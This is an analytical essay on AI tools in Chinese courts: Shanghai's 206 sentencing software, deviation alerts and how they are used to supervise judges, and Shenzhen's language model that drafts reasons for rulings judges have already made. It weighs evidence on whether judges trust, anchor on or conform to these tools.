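The simplest model of this type adds or subtracts a fixed number of months, called a weight, for each fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft of a certain value starts at 34 months. The victim's forgiveness takes off 4, repayment takes off 3, and an earlier conviction adds 3, so the program proposes 30. Training adjusts these weights until the model's proposals for old cases are close to the sentences courts gave. Wu and Lin describe the 206 system as using deep learning, in which the facts pass through many layers of calculation. Forgiveness may then change the proposal a lot in one case and hardly at all in another, so it has no single weight that anyone could look up.

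Mistakes can occur before the calculation starts. A thief who gives himself up can expect a lighter sentence. Shuai writes that a program easily recognizes a surrender when the file says the thief surrendered voluntarily, but may miss it when the file says that his parents came with him to the detectives' office, or that he ran to the police station after his sister scolded him. If surrender takes 5 months off the sentence in the invented model, a program that misses it proposes 30 months when it should propose 25.

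The prosecutor's charge also affects which cases the system shows. Shuai gives the example of stealing virtual property, such as items in an online game, which some courts treated as theft and others as a computer crime. If the prosecutor charged theft, the software retrieved only theft cases, so the judge saw no sign that other courts had classified the same conduct differently.

### What the judge cannot see

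Wu and Lin describe the algorithms as black boxes, whose workings the technology companies withhold by claiming trade secrets. In *司法人工智能*, an article on the legal risks of the 206 system, Liu Zifan (2022) argues that a developer might well be legally entitled to withhold the detailed workings on those grounds. Liu adds that disclosure alone would achieve little, because court staff and parties lack the training to understand an algorithm.

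Because the program's weights are hidden, a judge can't tell which factors its proposed sentence already reflects. Suppose it proposes 30 months for the theft, and the judge thinks the victim's forgiveness deserves a reduction of a tenth. If the program has already reduced the sentence for forgiveness, a judge who takes off another 3 months counts it twice. If it hasn't, a judge who accepts the figure doesn't count forgiveness at all. The judge could avoid both errors by working out the sentence from the beginning, but then the software would save no time.

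Knowing the size of the training set does not help a judge much either. Chinese provinces set their own thresholds for how much a thief must steal to reach a heavier sentencing band, so in a national set of 300,000 theft cases, courts will have applied different standards. A Shanghai judge would want to know how many of the cases came from Shanghai, how old they are, and whether the model adjusts for the differences.

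The judge then has to justify the sentence. Chinese courts have used written sentencing guidelines for more than a decade, as Cai Xilei (2023) notes in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案*, an article on sentencing databases. A judge might start from a benchmark of 40 months, take off 10 percent for forgiveness and 15 percent for surrender, and arrive at 30. The defendant can appeal on the ground that his surrender deserved 20 percent, and the higher court can rule on that. The program may also propose 30 months, but its proposal contains no steps that anyone could appeal against. The judge has to work out the justification separately, and after that the program's number is useful only as reassurance.

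Shuai proposes a rule that the 206 system's assessments could never be the sole basis for a conviction or sentence, and that judges would have to give reasons beyond the software's output. Shuai also wants courts to warn judges about the software's risks, so that they keep a general doubt about its accuracy.

People can trust a tool they don't understand if it has a good record. Doctors act on blood tests without knowing the chemistry because laboratories have compared the results with what patients turned out to have. Sentencing software can't be checked this way, because no later fact proves a sentence correct. Developers can only compare the program's proposals with sentences that judges gave, and a program that matched every one of them would also have copied whatever was unfair in them. Wu and Lin make this point about historical data in general.

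Guo and Yang (2025), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*, find no data clearly showing that software is more accurate than officials in decisions on detention, parole or sentence reduction. Yet some of those decisions could be checked, at least roughly, against whether the person fled or committed another crime.

The Supreme People's Court addressed opacity in its 2022 guidance on AI. Authorized bodies should be able to examine and test a system's logic, and courts should explain its abilities and limits in plain terms. But a model could pass an expert review under this guidance and still show the judge in the theft case only "30 months". According to the Oxford Institute, the guidance is also policy rather than enforceable regulation, and it leaves open whether courts must tell the parties that they used AI.

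### Evidence that judges discount the proposals

All this gives judges good reason to distrust a proposed sentence, but it is much harder to establish whether Shanghai's judges do. Neither Shuai nor Liu Zifan quotes a judge who set a proposal aside because its workings were hidden. The nearest evidence concerns other tools in other places. For example, judges in Jiangsu told Zuo Weimin before 2020 that they had never used their province's smart trial system, though they may simply have found it slow.

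Chinese writers on the 206 system have mostly worried that judges will rely on it too much. Liu Zifan, writing from outside the courts, predicts that judges with too many cases and strict time limits will come to depend on the software. Liu bases this prediction on an analogy with pupils who use homework apps and stop thinking for themselves.

The older literature on sentencing software doesn't settle the matter either, although Guo and Yang date the first completed Chinese system to 1993, after scholars had raised the idea in the 1980s. Stern and colleagues, whose 2021 article covers roughly the preceding five years, warned that automated analysis could weaken judges' authority, make court users less equal, and create new blind spots in the state's view of its own officials. They were concerned with judicial power, and they wrote before the current versions of these tools. *Towards Smarter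 and Fairer Justice?*, Papagianneas's review of the Chinese scholarship, identifies four ideas that guide the debate: efficiency, consistency, transparency combined with supervision, and fairness. Judges' belief in the software is not among them, which may help explain why so few people have asked about it.

### The acceptance figures from Shanghai

Wu and Lin report that cases prosecutors handled with AI support took 23 percent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations made with AI support and 65.6 percent of those made without it. The higher acceptance rate may suggest that judges trust the system, but in the summary Wu and Lin give neither the period nor the number of cases, so the margin of error for both percentages is unknown.

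However, these recommendations come from prosecutors, not the software. A prosecutor consults the system, decides what sentence to request and sends the request to the court. Judges who accept it are agreeing with a prosecutor, and they may not know or care whether a program helped.

Judges also have a legal reason to agree with a proposed sentence. Most Chinese criminal cases, 87 percent according to Wu and Lin, now go through plea leniency, in which a defendant admits guilt and accepts a proposed punishment in return for lighter treatment. Under Article 201 of the Criminal Procedure Law, added in 2018, courts in these cases should generally adopt the charge and sentence that prosecutors recommend, apart from listed exceptions. A judge may therefore accept a recommendation while thinking poorly of the prosecutor, the software or both. Sun Changyong (2025), who quotes the article in *论废止认罪认罚案件量刑建议的"一般应当采纳"条款*,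 argues for repealing the rule because it lets prosecutors bind the court on the sentence itself.

Comparing recommendations made with and without the software has a separate weakness, because prosecutors may use it in different kinds of cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges accept 80 percent of recommendations in easy cases and 50 percent in hard ones, whether or not the prosecutor used the software. If prosecutors use it mostly in easy cases and work without it mostly in hard ones, judges will accept a larger share of the recommendations made with it.

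| | Share of easy cases | Share of hard cases | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI support | 86% | 14% | 0.86 × 80 + 0.14 × 50 = 75.8% |
| Without AI support | 52% | 48% | 0.52 × 80 + 0.48 × 50 = 65.6% |

The mix of cases alone reproduces both published percentages and can also reproduce the time saving. If an easy case takes 10 days and a hard one 20, the group with AI support averages 11.4 days, 23 percent less than the other group's 14.8.

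Selection would have to be quite strong to explain the whole difference. In this example, the two groups' shares of easy cases differ by 34 percentage points. If judges' acceptance of easy and hard cases differed by only 15 points instead of 30, the shares would have to differ by 68. But some selection is likely, because Shuai's account suggests that the software works well for simple thefts and badly for cases with complicated facts, so prosecutors would have good reason to use it for the thefts. The two groups may also come from different years. Wu and Lin write that the system is expected to cover all of Shanghai's criminal cases, and if its use has grown steadily, the cases without it will tend to be older. Anything else that changed over those years, such as prosecutors' experience with plea leniency, would then look like an effect of AI.

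The software could also have a real effect on the acceptance rate without judges trusting it. Guo and Yang describe AI as a way to bring prosecutors' recommendations closer to the sentences that judges finally give. A model trained on past sentences in effect forecasts what the court will do. Suppose a judge would give 30 months whatever the prosecutor recommended. A prosecutor working alone asks for 34 months and the judge rejects the recommendation, while a prosecutor using the software asks for 30 and the judge accepts it. The acceptance rate rises even though the judge gives the same sentence.

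To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare recommendations for the same offence, in the same year and with similar facts. It would be even better to study a period when some district offices had the system and others were still waiting for it. If a gap remained, it would show that the software makes recommendations more acceptable, but not that judges trust the software.

### How the number reaches a judge who ignores the software

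In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin found anchoring among prosecutors: those who see the program's figure first find it very hard to move away from it, even when the case calls for a different sentence. This could also apply to judges, but the finding is about prosecutors, and the summary does not give the number Wu and Lin spoke to or watched.

Prosecutors' figures seem to influence judges in turn. Lin and Ma (2018) studied 520 sentences from a place they call K City and found that courts' decisions on prison terms, fines and probation all moved towards what prosecutors had recommended. This influence could be weaker when the court changed the charge or took a different view of the circumstances, or when the defendant had a lawyer. Their data predate the 2018 law.

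In a much larger study, *Bindingness or Determinacy* (submitted in July 2024), Lin and Li analysed 32,916 drunk-driving judgments to see whether that law made the difference. Judges adopted prosecutors' recommendations at an extremely high rate both before and after 2018, so the instruction to "generally adopt" them can't have been the main cause. The form of the recommendation mattered more: general recommendations, ranges and exact figures each influenced sentences differently. Lin and Li conclude that prosecutors have narrowed judges' discretion by making their recommendations more exact. Under official guidance from 2019, prosecutors should generally give an exact figure.

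Neither study proves anchoring on its own. A prosecutor and a judge who read the same file, know the same guidelines and have worked together for years will often arrive at the same sentence independently. Lin and Li allow for this, suggesting that the two sides may have reached a consensus on routine offences and that the exact figure then acts as an anchor within it. Drunk driving, with its short sentences and measured blood alcohol level, is also about the most routine kind of criminal case. In a complicated fraud there would be less consensus, and the prosecutor's number might have more influence or less.

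Still, these findings together show how judges could discount the software and also be influenced by it. In the theft example, with invented numbers, the prosecutor would have asked for 36 months but sees the system's 30 and settles on 32. The judge, who thinks the 206 system is useless and never opens it, would also have chosen 36 but reads the prosecutor's 32 in the file and gives 34. The program has shortened the sentence by two months even though the judge distrusts it, and the court's usage records would not show this.

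So judges can distrust the program while prosecutors anchor on its figures. There is some evidence that the program's figure influences the prosecutor's request and that the request influences the sentence, but the evidence for each step comes from different cases and different years. Fieldwork in Shanghai supports the first step, and court judgments, some of them more than eight years old, support the second. Following a sample of cases through both steps would show how much the program's first figure still influences the sentence.

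Judges who distrust algorithmic recommendations can guard against them only if they know which numbers came from an algorithm. A recommendation of 32 months looks the same whether the prosecutor took it from a program or from 20 years of experience. If it came from the 206 system, a judge who checks it on the court's copy would probably get a similar figure and might be falsely reassured, because the second figure is not an independent opinion. Liu Zifan raises this problem for evidence. Police, prosecutors and judges all use the same system, so each tends to repeat the conclusion of the one before, and the checks between them become a formality.

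Critics made a similar complaint about Chinese criminal procedure long before it involved software. According to a popular saying quoted in *Plea leniency and prosecution-centredness in China's criminal process*, the police cook the rice, the prosecutors deliver it and the judges eat it. The article argues that plea leniency has moved the centre of the process from the police to the prosecutors and further marginalised the courts. If so, a tool that influences prosecutors matters more for sentences than one aimed at judges.

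Lin and Ma found that having a lawyer may weaken the anchor, presumably because a lawyer gives the court reasons to depart from it. But according to Wu and Lin, defence lawyers cannot use the 206 system or challenge its algorithms, and often don't know that it was used. Prosecutors, meanwhile, may show a suspect the prediction during plea talks, for example that he faces three to five years and that a guilty plea now would bring a recommendation near the lower end. If he accepts, the case reaches the judge with the defendant already agreeing to a sentence recommendation that the program helped to set.

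### Forming a view before seeing the number

Wu and Lin suggest that judges should have to form an initial opinion before consulting the AI. The judge in the theft case would write down 36 months and a sentence or two of reasons, and only then see the program's proposal of 30. That way, the judge's own assessment exists before the number can influence it, and a judge who moves from 36 to 30 has to think about why. The program may have accounted for something the judge overlooked, such as repayment to the victim. If the judge finds no such reason, the original figure should stand.

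Wu and Lin say only that such safeguards could reduce the risks, and this one would come too late if it applied only to judges. Under the 2018 law, prosecutors in plea cases must send the court a recommendation, together with the defendant's signed acceptance of it. A judge normally reads the file before anyone opens the software, so the recommendation has already become an anchor. Courts could hide it until the judge has recorded a view, but the judge also has to check that the defendant accepted the deal freely, which is difficult without knowing its terms. A court could perhaps consider the sentence first and the agreement afterwards, though it would then have to read part of the file twice.

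Beginning with prosecutors would make more sense, because Wu and Lin observed the effect in them. A prosecutor would enter a proposed sentence, and the system would lock it before displaying the program's figure. If the final recommendation still matched the program's figure almost every time, the locked proposals would show how far prosecutors had moved. They would also record what prosecutors thought before seeing that figure, which acceptance rates cannot show.

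The procedure could easily become a formality. Someone who has handled 200 thefts with the system knows roughly what it will propose for the next one, so the program has already influenced their "independent" view. A busy official may type in a guess. Courts also run warnings on unusual sentences, so a judge who knows that leaders can see both figures has a reason to enter what they expect the program to propose. Judges would give a more honest first figure if nobody who appraises them could read it, though researchers could still study the figures without names.

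Cai proposes that judges instead use a sentencing information system, of the type that courts have used in Canada, Australia, Israel and several other countries. The judge searches past judgments for similar cases and sees how their sentences are distributed. For the theft, the system might show 80 similar cases with sentences between 20 and 44 months, half of them between 27 and 35. The judge could see that 36 months is on the high side but not unusual, open the cases above 35 months, and check whether those thieves also took an old woman's savings. Cai would keep the written guidelines as the basis and supplement them with the database.

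Unlike a single figure, a display like this gives the judge reasons to use or reject. It may also influence the judge less, if Lin and Li's finding that exact figures and ranges in prosecutors' recommendations affect judges differently also holds for software. It would have the same problems as similar-case search, including gaps in the archive and cases that match on the wrong facts, and it takes longer to read than one number. A judge with several hundred cases a year might look only at the middle of the range.

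## Deviation alerts: compliance under supervision

A deviation alert arrives after the ruling is drafted, so a judge who then changes the ruling admits a mistake or appears to. The Supreme People's Court asked for such alerts in December 2018, when its opinion on judicial responsibility told courts to use intelligent software to monitor cases whose handling or outcome deviates.

### From a draft to a warning

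Like the Jiangsu platform, the systems that Fan Chuanming describes compare the draft with a prediction based on similar past cases. Courts differ in how they do this, and the Jamestown Foundation found no standard type of smart court. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a research project and not a court system, shows one method. It trained a neural network on 460,486 records from China Judgments Online to predict sentences, then flagged those that looked far too light or too heavy. Legal experts examined two of the flagged cases, too few to show how often the flags are right.

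A simpler method uses the average past sentence and the standard deviation, which measures how widely sentences spread around that average. Suppose sentences for a certain kind of theft average 30 months with a standard deviation of 6, and the system warns the judge when a draft sentence is more than two standard deviations from the average. Any draft above 42 months or below 18 would trigger an alert.

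The judge's reason is that the thief was the victim's paid carer and took the money she had saved for an operation. The software records the sum stolen, the confession and the repayment, but neither of these facts. If thefts by carers average 40 months, the draft is only 4 months above the right comparison and should not trigger an alert. Shanghai's software may do better than this invented example. Jia Yu (2024), president of the city's high court, writes in *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts") that it can extract more than 400 data points from an average judgment. It still can't compare cases on a fact that earlier judges seldom wrote down.

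The threshold also misses bad sentences near the middle. If a thief who confessed and repaid everything should get 24 months, a draft sentence of 40 months is far too long but triggers no alert.

The SPC's plan for 2021 to 2025, which Fan cites, set a target of at least 90 percent accuracy for software that assists judges. A program could meet this target even if most of its alerts were wrong. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 drafts contain a real error, and the program classifies 90 percent of both faulty and sound drafts correctly. It flags 45 of the 50 faulty drafts but also 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only about a third of its 140 alerts point to a real error. A judge who has noticed this has good reason to distrust the next alert but may still have to answer it.

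### Who else sees it

In Luo's account, court leaders demand a justification, and Fan writes that the alerts are meant to help these leaders supervise. Jia describes checking and replying to alerts as part of a Shanghai judge's daily work.

Some alerts go straight to court leaders. When Shanghai's software found that certain lawyers' clients received probation far more often than normal, the high court treated this as a serious corruption risk. The system now flags those lawyers' cases to court leaders, who must review them closely within a fixed time.

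The platforms in Papagianneas's article mostly flag sensitive types of case rather than unusual sentences. But one of the four official types is a case that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one, so an inconsistent ruling can also attract a leader's attention. At Yibin, the leader must choose a response from a list, and the platform records a failure to respond. It can also freeze a case over a procedural fault, such as a missed deadline, until the judge reports to the leader and the leader releases it. The Jiangxi platform checks 41 points in the process for integrity risks, and higher courts may use its data to appraise both judges and leaders.

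Under the 2018 opinion, a leader who objects to the proposed result in one of these four types of case may send it to a meeting of specialist judges or to the adjudication committee, but may not force the judge to accept the leader's view. This gives the judge only limited protection, because the committee can decide the case itself. The leader also has something at stake. In *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因*, an article on why leaders supervise, Fan argues that supervision divides the court's appraisal targets among its judges and ties the quality of their trials to personnel decisions.

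### The judge's options

The judge with the 44-month draft can shorten the sentence, defend it, change how the case is entered, or leave the alert unanswered.

Luo documents judges' duty to defend the sentence, but not how often leaders accept the explanation. Some outliers should have a good explanation. Liu Lei (2026), in *差异化判决的说理义务及其逻辑展开*, argues that a judgment can legitimately differ from similar ones, and that the judge must then give reasons based on the facts, the values at stake or the reading of the law. The carer's breach of trust would be a factual reason. Liu Lei thinks judges sometimes depart from similar judgments too freely and sometimes too timidly. An explanation typed for a division head may meet the software's requirements, but the reasons also need to be in the judgment, where the defendant can read them.

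Critics of alerts expect judges to shorten the sentence in response. Luo writes that alerts discourage nuanced reasoning, but Luo's essay describes no ruling that a judge changed after receiving an alert.

A judge could also enter the theft under a more serious label, so that the program compares it with cases that received harsher sentences. This looks feasible because the systems partly depend on what court staff type in. Jiangxi's platform, for example, sends judges daily reminders to supply missing case information. But none of these studies records a judge entering a case misleadingly to avoid an alert, and Papagianneas notes that nobody yet knows how judges avoid or resist surveillance.

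Judges cannot ignore an alert where the software blocks the next step. Elsewhere, the evidence on whether they ignore alerts is indirect, because it concerns how much courts use their software, not deviation alerts in particular. The Jiangxi high court admitted that some local courts rarely used its platform, and Jia writes that some expensive older court systems had extremely low usage because engineers had designed them without understanding judges' work.

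The Yibin platform also lets a judge ask a superior, with one click, to start supervising the case. The superior can refuse, which is meant to stop judges from using the request to avoid responsibility for deciding. A judge who makes the request may have no opinion about the algorithm and only want someone senior to share the decision.

Jiangxi provides the most useful evidence of how judges behave when a platform gives them the chance to disagree. After a higher court changes a ruling or sends it back, the software prompts the first-instance judge to agree or object and records the exchange. According to Papagianneas, the court itself reported that first-instance judges were reluctant to object and that higher-court judges were unhappy when they did. Although these judges were responding to senior judges rather than to a program, their reluctance to object on record suggests that silence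 after an alert is poor evidence of agreement with it.

### What Luo found

An essay by Luo, a postdoctoral fellow at New York University's law school, comes closest to describing alerts from the judge's point of view. The essay came out of a workshop in July 2025. Luo doesn't state how many interviews were conducted or when the fieldwork took place, and identifies the sites only as a provincial high court and a court in Jiangsu.

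The paper treats mandatory search, deviation alerts and automatic drafting as parts of the same system of control. The search software flags drafts that depart from the cases it has retrieved, so a judge who finds those cases irrelevant may still have to explain why the ruling differs from them. Alerts can also be based on administrative guidelines, so a sentence that matches what other judges impose may still trigger a warning if it departs from what court management wants.

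Luo also reports that judges start from the outcome the software recommends and then look for precedents to justify it. This is the most direct statement available that judges search defensively, and it suggests the decision they are defending may have come from the software. Luo doesn't say how many judges work this way or in which kinds of case.

Much of the essay's persuasiveness comes from two quotations, but neither records a judge's reaction to an alert. In the first, the provincial high court described its reforms as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". This closely resembles the 2018 opinion, which called for supervision to move from watching individual people and cases to monitoring the whole court in real time. The quotation is therefore good evidence of what court managers intended, but weaker evidence of how judges experienced the reforms. The second,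 "multiple-choice justice", comes from judges, but they were describing the Jiangsu drafting platform.

Luo's argument about incentives is stronger. If only departures need an explanation, the rule creates a presumption against independent reasoning. A judge who writes 30 months for the carer can move on to the next file, while one who writes 44 has to persuade a superior first. A judge with several hundred cases a year will feel that difference even if every superior is reasonable.

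### Judges who can't see who is watching

Fan goes further and claims that judges will correct themselves before anyone objects. He draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's account of a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham. Inmates there are always visible from a central tower but cannot tell whether a guard is looking, so they behave as though one is. In a digital court, Fan argues, leaders can open any judge's cases and see the current stage, the judge's actions and how far they deviate from preset standards, while the judge cannot see the leaders.

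Shanghai's warning system for trials and enforcement had 23 warning points based on direct comparison, plus others based on less obvious patterns. The intermediate court in Taizhou, in Zhejiang province, used 60 risk indicators with red, yellow and blue alerts. With much of this supervision, nothing appears on the screen while the judge stays within the standards, but the judge knows the system is running.

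Fan predicts from this that a judge who weighs advantages and disadvantages will use less discretion and satisfy the formal standards, because doing so saves time, avoids blame and earns good appraisals. He considers the resulting uniformity superficial. In his view, judges should treat cases alike because the same principle applies to them, and applying it sometimes requires departing from the usual result. In the theft case, a 30-month sentence would look consistent but would ignore the reason the carer's crime was worse.

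Fan draws on policy documents, court publications, other scholarship and legal theory, and did not interview or survey judges. Papagianneas's article relies on official reports. Both are good sources on what court managers can see and do. Their accounts of how judges respond are inferences, though Fan's is plausible.

### The official defence

Jia cites Fan's article and accepts much of its description. He writes that the platform keeps the judge's work under its "gaze", but he considers this an improvement. He argues that appeals and spot checks find mistakes late and one at a time, and that judges under pressure to close cases cannot check everything themselves. By June 2024 Shanghai's courts had built 1,390 models to detect problems and embedded more than 320 of them in the case-handling system, where they can warn a judge before a case closes.

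Many of these models check for errors that have little to do with judicial discretion. After a road accident with several victims, for example, different judges may together order an insurer to pay more than its legal limit. No judge would notice this from a single file, but a program can detect it by comparing the files. Other models detect an overlooked drug conviction, or a civil judgment that awards money a criminal court has already ordered repaid. One model found 923 suspected cases in which people had used forged car sales to claim the auction money for Shanghai licence plates.

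Judges have good reason to trust alerts like these, because they can verify them. A judge can add up the insurance payments or look up the old conviction. The alert on the 44-month sentence can't be checked this way. It shows that the sentence is unusual, which the judge already knew. So an overall acceptance rate would mean little if it combined alerts about insurance limits with alerts about sentences.

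There is also some evidence of the disparities between judges that sentencing alerts are meant to catch. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, injury and traffic crimes. Differences between judges explained 5 to 11 percent of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, a few departed from it significantly, and even fewer did so for several crimes. Wu Yuhao recommends respecting the discretion of the majority and concentrating on the outliers.

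This suggests examining a judge's record instead of a single draft. Suppose a judge gives an average of 33 months in 50 thefts of the kind that average 30. Each sentence could still be below the 42-month threshold. But if the court assigns cases at random, averages would vary by chance by only about 0.85 months (6 divided by the square root of 50), so a gap of 3 months is very unlikely to be luck. The carer's 44 months would barely affect this average. Checking records would catch a consistently harsh judge without making judges defend every unusual sentence.

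Xiao, Ji and Niu, three authors from Shanghai's Hongkou court, propose adding deviation warnings to the platforms that recommend similar cases. Their proposal shows that alerts have some support within a district court, but one of the three belongs to the court's leadership and none speaks for its other judges.

### Whether rulings have changed

The claim that alerts make judges conform rests on evidence about rules, incentives and perceptions. Luo, Papagianneas and Fan do not report how many drafts were altered or compare sentences before and after a court introduced alerts. Wu and Lin have better data on a different tool, reporting how often judges accepted prosecutors' recommendations with and without AI support.

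There is stronger evidence that measurement in general changes how courts behave. *Bridging or Widening the Gap?* (Bao 2026), a master's thesis based on documents, examines software that scores the quality of cases. In 2024 the SPC reduced its quality indicators and stopped ranking courts, after finding that courts were pursuing the numbers for their own sake and that each level was setting stricter targets for the one below. If courts distort their work to improve an indicator, judges may well adjust a sentence to avoid an alert. But the distortions the SPC acknowledged came from targets and rankings, not from alerts, so they show only that such an effect is likely.

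Published judgments could help test whether judges trim their draft sentences to avoid alerts. If sentences in the theft example follow a bell curve, about 25 in every 1,000 should fall between 40 and 42 months and about 13 between 42 and 44. Trimming would leave too many in the first group and too few in the second. Courts like round figures, and 42 months is three and a half years, so sentences might cluster there anyway, and a researcher would have to compare the pattern with the years before the alerts began. Since 2023 courts have also promoted leaders' review of draft judgments along with new quality indicators, as Fan explains in *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*. If sentences became more uniform after that year, the software might have had nothing to do with it.

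### Compliance without trust

Even a clear rise in conformity would not show whether judges trust the alerts, because a judge who cuts a sentence from 44 months to 42 may agree with the program or may only want to avoid an argument with the division head. Whatever the motive, the judge is responsible for the shorter sentence. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that SPC president Zhang Jun repeated in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

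Refusing to comply is also ambiguous evidence of distrust. A judge who defends the 44 months has rejected one alert, perhaps because of a fact the software could not take into account, and may still trust the same system completely on insurance limits.

A court could distinguish judges' belief in an alert from pressure to comply with it by varying who sees it. Suppose that judges change 5 of 100 flagged drafts when the system hides the alert from everyone, 20 when only the judge sees it, and 50 when the division head sees it too. Judges would have changed the first 5 anyway. They change another 15 because the alert gives them a reason to reconsider, and the remaining 30 because the division head can see it. In an ordinary court, where the division head sees every alert, a manager would see only that judges changed 50 of 100 flagged drafts, and could easily mistake that for confidence in the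 software.

The records would miss some compliance. A judge who has learned the threshold can write 42 months in the first draft. No alert appears, no one asks for an explanation, and the system records the judge as agreeing with it.

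## Shenzhen's language model: the judge decides and the software writes the reasons

A Shenzhen judge who enters a ruling into the court's language model gets back written reasons that support it. The judge decides the outcome, so there is no proposed sentence to follow or reject. The main issue is therefore how critically judges read reasons that support their own rulings.

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court started the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company. John Zhuang Liu, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the system since its early stages, described its origins in an interview with the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经, *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The court lent the project 11 judges, who worked full time in a role much like that of product managers at a technology company. At launch, the model was about the size of GPT-3.5, the model behind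 the first version of ChatGPT. Its training data included statutes, judgments, legal scholarship and answers from the SPC's question-and-answer platform, about two trillion Chinese characters in all. The developers have since updated the underlying model.

The courts introduced the system for all civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024 and added administrative and criminal cases later, according to *人工智能司法应用的深圳实践* (2026), a white paper on the project. Forty judges helped to develop the system and more than 300 tested it, either before the launch or for later versions.

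### One case from filing to judgment

In a hypothetical case, a factory sells a trading company 20,000 phone chargers for 600,000 yuan. Seven months after delivery, the company complains that many of them overheat and refuses to pay, so the factory sues. Under China's Civil Code, goods count as meeting the contract if the buyer fails to report a defect within a reasonable time. This time limit doesn't apply if the seller knew or should have known that the goods were faulty.

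The software helps check the factory's application to file the suit. Once the court accepts the case, the system extracts the parties, dates, sums and evidence from the electronic file and builds an index. According to the white paper, this can cut a day of reading to tens of minutes in some situations. The system then uses the complaint, the defence and the evidence to summarize the facts and list the disputed issues: whether the chargers were defective, whether the company complained in time, and how much it owes.

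Before the hearing, the system drafts an outline with questions for the parties, such as when the company first tested a charger. Liu says the court considers these most useful to less experienced judges. During the hearing, the system can also analyse statements as people make them, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025).

After the hearing, the judge concludes that seven months was too long and that the company must pay. The model drafts the reasons only after the judge has entered the findings of fact, the applicable law and the result. While drafting, it searches a database of statutes and other official sources and works from the passages it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The judge, who can trace these passages to their source, corrects the draft and completes the judgment. The courts say they have ruled out any button that would produce the conclusion.

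The file also contains an email in which the factory's engineer warned a manager about overheating before the chargers shipped. That email removes the time limit, so the judge's ruling is wrong. If the system's summary lists the email among 40 other messages without comment, the judge may decide the case without opening it. The judge's decision would then depend on the software's summary, even though the software is supposed to leave that decision to the judge.

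Chen Bing and Xu Qidi of Nankai University make the same point in general terms in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线* (2026). They argue that summaries of evidence and rankings of similar cases look like mere assistance but affect the order in which judges receive information and how they understand a case.

### Why judges may go on deciding first

According to *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025), a case study of the Shenzhen court, judges make an initial decision, the model generates reasoning based on it, and the judges revise that reasoning into the final judgment. Liu visited about 20 judges and developers between July and November 2024, during the system's first five months, and has stayed in close contact with them.

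Liu and Li consider this pattern typical and expect it to remain stable however much AI improves, because the judge is responsible for the ruling. In the interview, Liu predicted that it would last at least ten years, partly because AI cannot yet assess complex evidence and decide what happened.

The technical argument is the weaker one, because language models have improved a great deal since Liu's visits. In 2026 the Shenzhen courts also added agents, programs that plan their own steps, to the system. A judge can now ask an agent a question and get an answer based on the case file. Agents for particular types of dispute also extract the key facts, do legal calculations and offer what the white paper calls in-depth analysis. A judge who asks whether seven months was too late may receive something close to a proposed ruling before forming a view.

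Responsibility is a better reason to expect that a judge will always sign the judgment than to expect that the judge will read the file first. A judge who answers for a ruling for life might study the file with extra care, or might ask the software for its analysis at the start to avoid missing anything. Either approach would be sensible, and both would involve the same three steps on the court's computer.

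The *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, which the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data released in 2026 with the Shenzhen court and a Tsinghua University institute, forbid courts to give an agent the power to decide or approve anything. They also list the "improper transfer of core judicial decision-making powers" as a risk. A court can enforce the ban on formal delegation, since its system either accepts a ruling from an agent or doesn't. Stopping a tired judge from adopting an agent's analysis and entering it as their own would be much harder.

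### Reasons that arrive after the decision

Liu and Li worry most about the middle step. Drawing on behavioural science research, they propose that the exchange between judge and model may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed. Liu says in the interview that the model always supplies selected information and a well-organized argument for the initial decision, while the judge loses the chance to reflect that writing the judgment would have provided. Liu and other researchers call the result an "echo of bias".

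In the charger case, a judge who writes the reasons by hand has to explain why the complaint came too late. The judge opens the Civil Code to copy out the rule, reads on to the exception for sellers who knew about the fault, wonders whether it applies, and goes back to the factory's emails. A judge who uses the model receives three pages on why seven months is too long to wait before complaining about a product that a buyer can test in an afternoon. Everything in the draft is accurate, including the dates and the article it cites, but it doesn't mention the exception, and the judge finishes reading more confident than before.

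That confidence would be a mistake. Suppose the judge is 70 percent sure that the factory should win, which is odds of 7 to 3. If an independent colleague who is right four times out of five read the file and agreed, the odds would rise fourfold, to 28 to 3, and the judge could reasonably be about 90 percent sure. But the model argued for the factory because the judge had entered that result, and it would have written equally fluent reasons for the trading company if the judge had entered the opposite. The reasons therefore carry no information about who should win, and the judge should still be 70 percent sure.

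In practice, a judge may learn a little from a draft. If the model can find only weak support for a ruling, the draft may read badly, and an alert judge will take this as a warning. With a more capable model, the judge gets fewer such warnings because the model can write a respectable defence of almost any result. This may be why Liu thinks the risk of entrenching a judge's bias grows as the model gets better at legal reasoning. A more skilful draft can also hide a mistake better, even though greater accuracy would normally be a reason to trust a tool more.

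Judges might protect themselves by having the model argue both sides. A judge who also asks for the best reasons in favour of the trading company would probably see the exception in that draft's first paragraph, since it is the company's strongest argument. The judge can learn something from comparing the two drafts, but not from either one alone. However, a second draft doubles the reading, and a judge has little reason to order one in a case that already seems clear.

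There are good reasons to doubt that the software changes much. Judges usually decide before they write, and their written reasons have never been a reliable record of what moved them. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, conducted years before Shenzhen had its model, precedents influenced Chinese judges, who then rarely mentioned them in their reasons. Judges who have a human assistant draft a judgment also receive a text that supports their own conclusion. But an assistant who has read the emails and sees a problem can tell the judge, while whether a model does so depends on how its developers set it up and what the judge asks.

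*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* reports an experiment, also with serving Chinese judges, in which some of them received material designed to make them dislike a defendant. Judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it than judges who went straight to the decision. This is evidence that writing can help judges correct their mistakes, but a judge who has already announced a result to colleagues and then writes the justification may not benefit in the same way. If so, judges lose less by using the model than Liu and Li fear.

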